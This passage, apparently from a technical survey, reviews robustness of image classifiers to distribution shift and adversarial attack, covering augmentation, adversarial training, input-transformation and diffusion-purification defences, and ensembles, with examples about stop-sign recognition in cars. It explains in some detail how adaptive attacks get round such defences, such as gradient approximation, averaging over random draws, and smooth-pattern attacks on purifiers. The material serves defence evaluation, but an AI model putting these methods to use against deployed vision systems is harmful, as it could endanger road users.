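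Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five strengths. They excluded operations from AugMix that resembled the corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. AugMix lowered the error rate of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random chains of operations alone lowered it to 17.0%, and blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, so most of the gain came before the consistency penalty was added.

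AugMix also made predictions steadier. On short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter, networks with ordinary training changed their answer between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time on average, compared with 1.6% for networks trained with AugMix. This would help a car that processes a stream of frames, although a network can also give the same wrong answer in every frame.

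### Making new images with a damaged network

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which produces stranger images. It passes each training image through a network that outputs another image, and randomly disrupts the network's weights and internal signals along the way, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with unfamiliar textures and distortions. The researchers used two networks, one that compresses and reconstructs images and one that increases their resolution. They made a distorted copy of the ImageNet training set with each network, and trained a classifier on both copies and the originals.

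The image-making network doesn't need to be trained. A variant that used networks with random weights did about as well on the renditions in ImageNet-R, with an error rate of 57.6% compared with 57.8% for the trained ones.

On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's error score fell from 76.7 to 60.4 with DeepAugment, and to 53.6 with DeepAugment and AugMix together. MEMO lowered the same score only to 69.9 and, unlike the two augmentations, adds computation each time the model runs. A larger network scored 51.7 after pre-training on about a billion Instagram photographs, and 44.5 with the two augmentations instead of that pre-training.

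These scores date from 2020, and newer designs have better baselines. RVT, the transformer in the MEMO tests, scored 49.4 without any copies at run time.

Tests on artificial corruption may exaggerate the benefit of augmentation. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also tested the networks on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. The two augmentations together reduced ResNet-50's error rate on these from 58.7% to 51.7%. This gain is useful but smaller than the one on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs, where the average error rate fell from 65% to 45%.

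Neither augmentation helped much when the objects themselves looked different, since altering an image's texture does not change the design of the object in it. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of business from photographs of shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico misclassified 27.2% of new images from those countries and 56.7% of images from France. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

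### Augmentation beside ensembles

Two studies tested AugMix and ensembles on the same corrupted images. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (Stickland and Murray, 2020) used BatchEnsemble, a lightweight ensemble whose members share most of their weights and differ only by small learned adjustments. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) also tested deep ensembles of four separately trained networks. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C, with single networks from the original AugMix tests for comparison.

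| Study | System | Ordinary training | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One ResNeXt | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Stickland and Murray | Four ResNeXts sharing most weights | 27.0% | 11.5% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 11.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | Four separate Wide ResNets | 23.2% | 10.5% |

AugMix lowered the error rate by 12.7 to 16.6 percentage points. The ensembles made much less difference. Stickland and Murray's single ResNeXt had an error rate of 26.5% with ordinary training, slightly lower than their ensemble's. The four separate Wide ResNets did better than the single one, but each was also larger, so ensembling may explain only part of the improvement.

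The comparison is inexact because Stickland and Murray left out AugMix's consistency penalty, which may explain why their four-member ensemble did no better than one network with the full method. Even so, AugMix was clearly a better choice for these corruptions than adding three more networks.

Extra ensemble members helped more on ordinary images. With Stickland and Murray's version of AugMix, the ensemble reduced the error rate from 4.0% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.0% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100. Augmentation and ensembling seem to correct partly different errors, so a system with enough computing power could use both.

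### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Developers can also collect more varied images. The best-known example is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign". CLIP was much more robust to natural distribution shifts than earlier classifiers, but it differed from them in several ways at once.

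Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to isolate the cause. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy one would expect from its score on ordinary ones:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − b(acc_ordinary(f)),

where b is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. Most such models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by a similar procedure, while CLIP models lose about 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, they would score about 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

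To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two sets were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

The researchers then took about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using a simple text search to find the labels. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. Language added little to this, as a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

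Further tests ruled out the wording of the text prompts and the training objective as causes of CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had found that removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of images. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause.

Their experiments give stronger evidence for the effect of the training distribution than for the effect of diversity, because Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet's in many ways and the researchers did not increase variety while keeping everything else fixed. Still, a different training set can provide effective robustness, whereas Abe and colleagues' findings imply that an ensemble provides little.

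### Has the model already seen the test?

A large web collection may contain images much like those in the test sets, in which case the shift is smaller than it seems. *The Many Faces of Robustness* had already raised this problem about the Instagram photographs. Pre-training on them reduced a network's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many drawings and cartoons, which ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude.

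In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on a large collection of web images after removing those that closely resembled the test sets. Performance fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near-copies of test images were not the main explanation for CLIP's generalization. The same group's *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated natural photographs from renditions. Models trained on only one of these styles did much worse on the other, so a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on images in the same style as the test images.

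This weakens the claim that varied data teaches a network to handle unfamiliar conditions, but it matters less to someone building a car's perception system. If training on snowy streets makes snow familiar, the car benefits whether or not researchers would still call snow a distribution shift. But the developers have to know which conditions to collect data on, or collect so broadly that they include most of them by accident.

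Newer benchmarks such as *LAION-C* (2025) use distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale collections. LAION-C's six kinds of distortion were difficult for many current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. The robustness of large models is therefore unlikely to come only from familiarity with the test conditions.

### Training on attacks

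Random alterations give little protection against an attacker, who searches for the one alteration that works. Adversarial training includes that search in the training process. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where L is the training loss, E averages over the training images, and the maximum is over all changes δ that alter no pixel by more than a limit ε. For each image, the software works out how to change every pixel to increase the loss and takes several small steps in that direction, staying within the limit. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. The altered images change as the network does, because each new version of the network has different weaknesses.

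The search in adversarial training can make it take about ten times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of four CIFAR-10 networks, it raised the average error rate on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%, while the error rate on corrupted images fell only from 29.0% to 27.2%. It can even make a network worse at recognizing images with corruptions such as snow. On ImageNet-C, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an error score of 94.0, compared with 76.7 for an ordinary one.

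Adversarial training needs far more images than ordinary training, and generated images can supply them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained image generators on the CIFAR-10 training set and added their output to it. Against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, almost nine percentage points above the previous best result without outside photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a more realistic generator and reached 70.69%, with 93.25% accuracy on clean images.

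The generated pictures help even though the generators had learned only from the photographs the classifier already had. The pictures can fill in the space between known examples, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise each training image and its attacked versions separately. They cannot supply facts about the world that are missing from the original photographs, such as what a Japanese stop sign looks like.

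RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences using a standard set of strong attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported about 74% robust accuracy on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 test, using larger networks and more generated data. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the record to 75.28% by filtering a trained network's internal signals, without changing the training data. The scaling study predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people cannot recognise the original object either.

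The record-holding network still misclassified a quarter of the attacked images, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and the network had trained for this kind of attack. The limit on how much each pixel can change also excludes the stickers on the stop sign, which change a few areas drastically.

### Different data for different models

More varied training data can be an alternative to using several models, but it can also make several models more useful by giving them different weaknesses.

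In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022) compared ImageNet classifiers that differed in training settings, architecture, training method or dataset. For each pair, they measured how often exactly one of the two was right. The more the training differed, the less correlated the errors were. Combining two models that each scored about 76.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%, a gain of about 7 points. Ashukha and colleagues' five similar ResNet-50s gained only 2.7 points, so combining two sufficiently different models can improve accuracy more than combining five similar ones.

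The pair got 16.6% of images wrong. If averaging seldom gets an image right when both models got it wrong, the models shared at most about 71% of their errors. That is still a lot of overlap for models trained so differently, presumably because some photographs are ambiguous or mislabelled.

Varying only the design of the networks is less reliable. Rosales and colleagues' 2023 study of corrupted images found that networks of different designs differed most in their predictions, their internal signals and the parts of the image that influenced them. But mixing designs did not consistently produce a good ensemble. On corrupted images, the members' average accuracy predicted the ensemble's gain better than either of the diversity measures tested. Combining networks cut from one larger network, with shared weights, produced a gain of less than 0.04 percentage points.

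Choosing the right single network sometimes mattered more. When Rosales and colleagues covered images with lines, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 35.0% for ResNet-50 and from 81.3% to 55.3% for a vision transformer of similar size.

A developer with two datasets could train a separate model on each or one model on both. Doran and Reif (2020) tried a simple version of this choice in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half, trained two identical networks, one on each half, and added their output scores.

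| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First half only | 99.42% |
| Second half only | 99.56% |
| Both networks combined | 99.57% |
| One network, all the digits | 99.58% |

The pair misclassified one more of the 10,000 test digits than the single network did, and needed twice the computation. It was also slightly worse in two other versions of the experiment, which stored the networks' numbers at different precisions. Doran and Reif also paired networks of different precision that had all trained on the full set, and these pairs scored between 99.63% and 99.66%. The harm from training each network on less data outweighed any benefit from keeping the data separate.

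Splitting a dataset at random does little to make models differ, because both halves contain the same kinds of digit. Splitting it by condition would do more, as in the earlier example of two networks with opposite strengths in snow. But one network trained on both collections might learn to read signs in both conditions, and it wouldn't need a selector to choose between answers. Separate training sets are most useful when developers can't pool the data, or when they want to keep errors in one dataset from affecting every model.

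Developers can also train all members of an ensemble on the same images but augment them differently for each member. Stickland and Murray used a different strength of augmentation for each of their four members. This slightly improved the calibration of the ensemble's probabilities on corrupted images but had no clear effect on the error rate.

### When the probabilities become too cautious

Augmentation and ensembling can interfere with each other. Wen and colleagues studied Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% stop sign and 30% speed limit sign gets the label "70% stop, 30% speed limit". Mixup makes networks less confident, which is usually good for a single network because single networks tend to be overconfident.

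Averaging networks' predictions also lowers confidence. If one network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.6, their average confidence is 0.75, but the average probability for "stop" is at most 0.65. The ensemble's highest averaged probability cannot exceed its members' average confidence, yet the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident, and Mixup makes this worse.

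In a deep ensemble of four networks on CIFAR-10, Mixup raised accuracy from 96.7% to 97.1% but made the ensemble underconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points. A car that stops only when the probability of "stop" passes a threshold could then fail to stop at signs the ensemble had classified correctly. On corrupted images, where networks are usually overconfident, the lower confidence reduced the gap from 9.8 to 8.0 points.

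Wen and colleagues' remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares the model's confidence with its accuracy for every class on a separate set of labelled images. In their CIFAR-10 tests, CAMixup rarely used Mixup for cars and ships, which are easy to recognise, but used it for cats and dogs during more than 80% of training.

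CAMixup reduced a weight-sharing ensemble's calibration gap from 6.4 to 1.2 points with almost no loss of accuracy. It was less successful with the deep ensemble, whose gap fell from 6.2 to 1.9 points but remained larger than without Mixup. On corrupted images, however, it reduced the deep ensemble's gap to 4.4 points.

AugMix leaves the labels unchanged, so Wen and colleagues expected it to avoid the problem. It did on CIFAR-10, where the gap was 0.6 points on clean images and 3.3 on corrupted ones, the best deep-ensemble results in their tests. But on CIFAR-100, adding AugMix to the deep ensemble widened the gap on clean images from 2.1 to 5.1 points. Keeping the labels intact is evidently not always enough. Developers who combine augmentation with an ensemble need to check the calibration of the combined output, because well-calibrated members can still produce a poorly calibrated ensemble.

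## Do input transformations stop an attacker who knows about them?

Adversarial training protects a network by changing its weights, which is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Transforming each image before the network receives it takes less computation and is meant to erase whatever an attacker has added. Developers can add this step to an existing network, and several of these defences looked very strong when first published.

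### What the attacker can change and know

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In most of the tests below, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, typically 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255 of the pixel's range. People barely notice the smaller changes.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's weights and the whole defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows the possible choices and their probabilities, but not which the system will make for a particular image. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the weights. The attacker may be able to send images to the system and see its answers, or may have to build the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target.

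The white-box setting is reasonable for cars, since an attacker could buy the same model and extract its software. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing threat model should at least reveal the network's design and training method and let the attacker query the system. They also object to artificial limits on computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

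A fair test also needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. One successful attack shows that a defence fails, but to prove it robust, its developers would have to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed.

### How a transformation might erase an attack

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. Suppose it groups the 256 possible values into eight bins of 32. If pixel values are spread evenly, rounding erases a change of 8 in three quarters of the pixels, because they stay in the same bin. The other quarter cross into the next bin and change by a full level, about four times the original amount. An attacker who knows the bin boundaries can concentrate on pixels whose values are close to one.

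JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, where small adversarial changes often lie. *Shield* (2018), which proposed a JPEG-based defence, recommended using it only alongside other defences.

Random resizing and padding is meant to prevent an attacker from predicting the exact image the model will receive. One version resizes an image 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position in a black square 331 pixels wide. This allows 12,528 arrangements, and an attacker's change to the image that works in one arrangement may not work in another.

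Purification uses a model of what ordinary images look like to rebuild the picture. The strongest purifiers use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier first adds noise to the image x,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a is 0.9, the noise is typically about ten times as large as an adversarial change of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and ideally the adversarial change goes with it. Too little noise leaves the change in place and too much hides the stop sign. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that accuracy on clean images fell as the amount of noise rose, and that a moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

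### Hidden gradients

An attacker usually finds a harmful change by following the gradient, which tells how the loss L would respond to a small change in each pixel. Each step of the standard attack is

x ← x + s · sign(∇L(f(x), y)),

where f is the network, y is the true label and s is the step size. The attack then moves any pixel that has gone past the limit ε back inside it.

When a transformation g is placed in front of the network f, the attacker needs the gradient of L(f(g(x)), y). Rounding makes this gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. Random resizing gives a different gradient each time, and a purifier with many steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. The standard attack then stalls, even though images that fool the network may still exist within the attacker's perturbation limit.

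Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and describe ways around them. If g leaves the image roughly as it was, the attacker can run g as usual but pretend that it does nothing when calculating the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. More generally, the attacker can replace the transformation g with any smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If g is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws to find one change that works on most of them.

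Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The table shows three defences that transform the input. The first row shows the best of several transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, by Guo, Rana and colleagues, who also tried bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression.

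| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack that covered many arrangements as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and counted it as a success only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

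Hidden gradients can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attack lowered this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

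Some of these defences could be broken without a special attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked random resizing and padding without averaging over random draws. The attack succeeded every time with 200 gradient calculations per image, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. The direction of each step varied, but the variation averaged out over many steps.

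### A barrage of random transformations

An obvious response was to add more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, introduced BaRT, which applies many individually weak transformations to each image in random order and at random strengths. To account for hidden gradients, they tested it with an attack that averaged over random draws, and they trained small networks to imitate the transformations and supply the attack with gradients. BaRT still achieved up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. Under one attack, this meant 36% instead of 1.5%, according to Sitawarin's talk *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (2022).

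Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the imitations were the weak point. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt BaRT with advice from its developers and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

| How the attack calculated gradients | BaRT's accuracy |
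|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Through the imitation networks | 52.3% |
| As if the transformations did nothing | 36.5% |
| Exactly where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. Each output pixel in an imitation could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the imitation could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. BaRT also applies its transformations in sequence, so one bad imitation can ruin the gradient for the whole sequence.

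Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used a pool of 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and an automatic search to tune how strongly and how often the defence applied each one. The standard attack with averaging lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, lowered it to 85.5%, and their own attack lowered it to 6.3%.

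The stronger attack mainly made the gradient estimates less noisy. It averaged the network's raw scores over the transformed copies before calculating the loss, and it carried part of each step's direction into the next. It also gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. It needed no more knowledge of the defence than the standard attack did. An adaptive test can therefore still overstate a defence's robustness by more than 60 percentage points if the search is inefficient.

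The tuned defence offered some protection on CIFAR-10, keeping 29.9% accuracy under attack. Two adversarially trained networks did better, with 45.3% and 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% and 33.2% on Imagenette. Combining the random transformations with adversarial training gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Imagenette, still below adversarial training alone. The researchers think the attacks used in training were too weak, because the attack needed more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength and they could run only 50.

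Sitawarin and colleagues describe the defence as an ensemble whose members share weights and differ only in their transformations. The attacker sees some members and has to mislead others. On Imagenette this was evidently easy, even with thousands of possible transformed copies of an image, because the same network processed them all.

### Purifying with a diffusion model

In 2022 Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, compared with the 66.10% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with adversarial training and generated images. DiffPure also worked without retraining the classifier.

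Nie and colleagues had attacked the defense with approximate gradients. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and ordinary software keeps each step's intermediate results in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved only the image after each step and recalculated the rest when needed. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used a similar method and corrected several errors in earlier versions, such as slight mismatches between the denoising steps in the forward and backward calculations.

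The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under increasingly effective tests.

| Tested by | Gradients | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | As if the purifier did nothing | Average of 50 purified copies | 86.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate | One purified copy | 70.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 purified copies | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten purified copies | 39.5% |
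| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All ten purified copies right | 17.2% |

The two exact attacks on combined copies gave closely matching results, although they used different networks and test images, and only a few hundred images each. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a purified ResNet-50 to 22%, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported. *ADBM* (2024) had already judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and had also switched to full gradients.

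An attack that approximates the transformation as doing nothing defeated JPEG in 2018 but barely affects DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation is close for JPEG and simple filters, which leave a clean image almost unchanged, but poor for a diffusion purifier, which alters even clean images substantially.

Combining purified copies of an image, a form of input diversity, clearly helps. DiffPure purifies an image once and classifies the result, so a single unlucky draw is enough to cause an error. Compared with a system that must be right every time, a majority vote over ten copies raised accuracy under attack from 17.2% to 39.5%. That is still well below the 91.0% of images the system classified correctly before the attack.

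Kassis and colleagues then altered neighbouring pixels together, in smooth patterns, because the purifier's noise tends to drown out fine-grained changes to individual pixels. They limited the change with a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a cap on each pixel. Even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, and with a smaller vote it fell to 0% on ImageNet. The attack also reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%. DiffPure's developers mainly tested a different threat model, but someone altering a real stop sign has no reason to keep to a limit on each pixel.

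The purifier MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the original only as a guide. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was over 92%. The guidance involves a gradient, so the attack needed the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy with a majority vote fell to between 26% and 28%, lower than for DiffPure.

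The diffusion model used for purification is itself a neural network, and Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with correct gradients steers it as well as the classifier. The purifier can therefore help create the misleading image. This undermines the rationale for purification, which was that a diffusion model produces only realistic images and adversarial images are not realistic. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers seldom restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes into a consistent direction. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who also knew the purifier's random draws, and concluded that its protection came mainly from randomness rather than from removing the changes.

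Researchers continue to propose better purifiers. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth-pattern attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0% and reports that its own method is substantially more robust. *NADD* (2026) uses few enough denoising steps for testers to calculate full gradients, which should make its results easier to check. After BaRT and DiffPure, though, it would be unwise to rely on a new purifier's figures until other groups have tried to break it.

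Attacking a purifier still takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) used two data-centre graphics processors for two days to attack a weakened version with only nine denoising steps. On 64 images that were correctly classified before the attack, estimated worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%. The computation required might discourage a vandal, but an attacker who wants to make one sticker for one type of sign needs to do it only once.

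### Protection against invariance

Gao and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt random transformations. A transformation cannot stop an attack on a network that is invariant to it, meaning that the network gives the same answer with or without the transformation.

A network that was not trained on transformed images makes more mistakes when ordinary images are transformed. Developers therefore train it on transformed images until its accuracy recovers, but this makes the network more invariant to the transformations and so removes the protection they provided.

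Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with images that consist of a single number x. For "stop" signs, x follows a bell curve centred on 1, and for other signs one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers "stop" if x is positive. An attacker can move x by up to ε. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is

Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v.

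The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to x. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many random draws removes the remaining noise. With ε = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the added number, their formulas give these results:

| System | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
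| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Same, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, in the middle column, rises when the defence is added and falls back as accuracy recovers. Accuracy under attack, in the last column, is never higher than with no defence. The random number makes the classifier misidentify many signs before any attack, and the correct answers that remain are harder for an attacker to change.

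The same pattern appeared in real networks on Imagenette. Training on images altered by up to six of BaRT's transformations raised accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With random noise at high levels, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label almost never succeeded before the network was trained on noisy images, but succeeded much more often afterward.

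Some transformations still help despite the trade-off. The theorem covers a simplified setting, and in the experiments with noise, training weakened the protection without eliminating it. Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on its transformations, kept 29.9% accuracy under a strong attack, while an ordinary network kept none. Averaging over many noisy copies of an input can also provide a provable guarantee against small changes. In one dimension, the vote over these copies restores the original classifier, but with real images it can produce a smoother one.

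The trade-off conflicts with the training that helps under distribution shift, because the more AugMix makes a network insensitive to alterations, the less those alterations can protect it from an attacker at run time.

Gao and colleagues suggest randomising over parts of the task that a system can solve independently, such as different frequency bands in speech or different kinds of sensor data in vision. An attack would then have to succeed on every part. This is more like using separate sensors or models than transforming one image.

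### Attackers who know less

Transformations are more useful against attackers who cannot calculate gradients through them. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) notes in its survey of defences that randomised defences work against attackers with little or partial knowledge but fail in the white-box setting.

How well input transformations work depends on the attack. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, built attacks on ordinary networks and tested them unadapted on defended ones. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the attacks succeeded 8.0% to 50.1% of the time against random resizing and padding, and 9.4% to 56.0% of the time against a network that had trained on attacks but did not transform its input. Resizing and padding may therefore have contributed little of the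 protection, particularly if the network used with them had also trained on attacks.

The most successful of these attacks used input diversity. Guo and colleagues averaged the gradient over seven versions of each image at different resolutions, which kept the attack from depending on details of one network. When built on one of the networks, the attack had a 25.3% success rate against resizing and padding, compared with 8.0% for an older method that also resized and padded the image at random.

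An attacker who can query the system gradually learns how the defence works. Randomness makes each answer less informative, which can stop an attacker who has only a few queries. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker with more queries may work out which transformations the system uses and then average over them offline, unless the developers keep changing them.

Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that testing a random defence once per image understates this risk. Suppose a purifier fails on an altered sign in 5% of frames, independently each time. A car that processes 60 frames as it approaches has a 95% chance of misreading the sign at least once. A vote across frames would correct most such errors, but some commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory, so one false detection could be enough to mislead the car.

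## Do several models stop such an attacker?

Transformed copies of an image all pass through the same network, so an attacker has to cause errors in only one model. With several separately trained models, the attacker needs an alteration that causes errors in enough of them to change the combined answer. This is harder when the models share fewer weaknesses, but separately trained networks share many.

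### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others that the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. Attackers who don't have a system's weights rely on it when they attack a substitute network they have trained themselves.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, measure transfer from network F to network G as

Pr[G(x′) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y],

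where x′ is a version of image x altered to fool F. This is the share of successful attacks on F that also work on G. It resembles Machida's α, the share of one model's errors that another model also makes, except that an attacker now chooses the inputs. Low overlap on ordinary photographs therefore promises little. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that researchers developed the usual measures of ensemble diversity for independently drawn inputs, which attacked images are not.

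Adding ordinary networks barely helps. In one of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, transferred attacks left a single ResNet-18 with 16.1% accuracy, an ensemble of three with 16.4% and an ensemble of nine with 17.0%.

Ensembles that mixed network designs were only slightly more accurate under attack than single-design ensembles in tests by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. The strongest of five transferred attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for five networks of one design and to 10.6% for five networks spanning four designs. The attacker knew the designs and trained a matching set of substitute networks.

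Larger differences in design between the models can help more. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, found that convolutional networks and transformers tend to rely on different parts of an image, and that attacks transfer less well from one type to the other. But newer attacks, including their own, narrow this gap by targeting both types at once.

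### Attacking the combined output

An attacker who has every member's weights does not need transfer. If a system averages N networks, its output is

F(x) = [f₁(x) + … + f_N(x)] / N,

which is just one larger network. The attacker can follow its gradient as usual, at about N times the computation per step.

The attack doesn't have to fool most of the members. Suppose an alteration lowers three networks' "stop" probabilities to 0, 0.7 and 0.7, and the remaining probability in each goes to "speed limit 45". The mean for "stop" is then 0.47, so the system gives the wrong answer although two of its three networks are still right. A majority vote would give the right answer here, but a later test shows that an attacker can also make a vote fail by following the gradient of the average.

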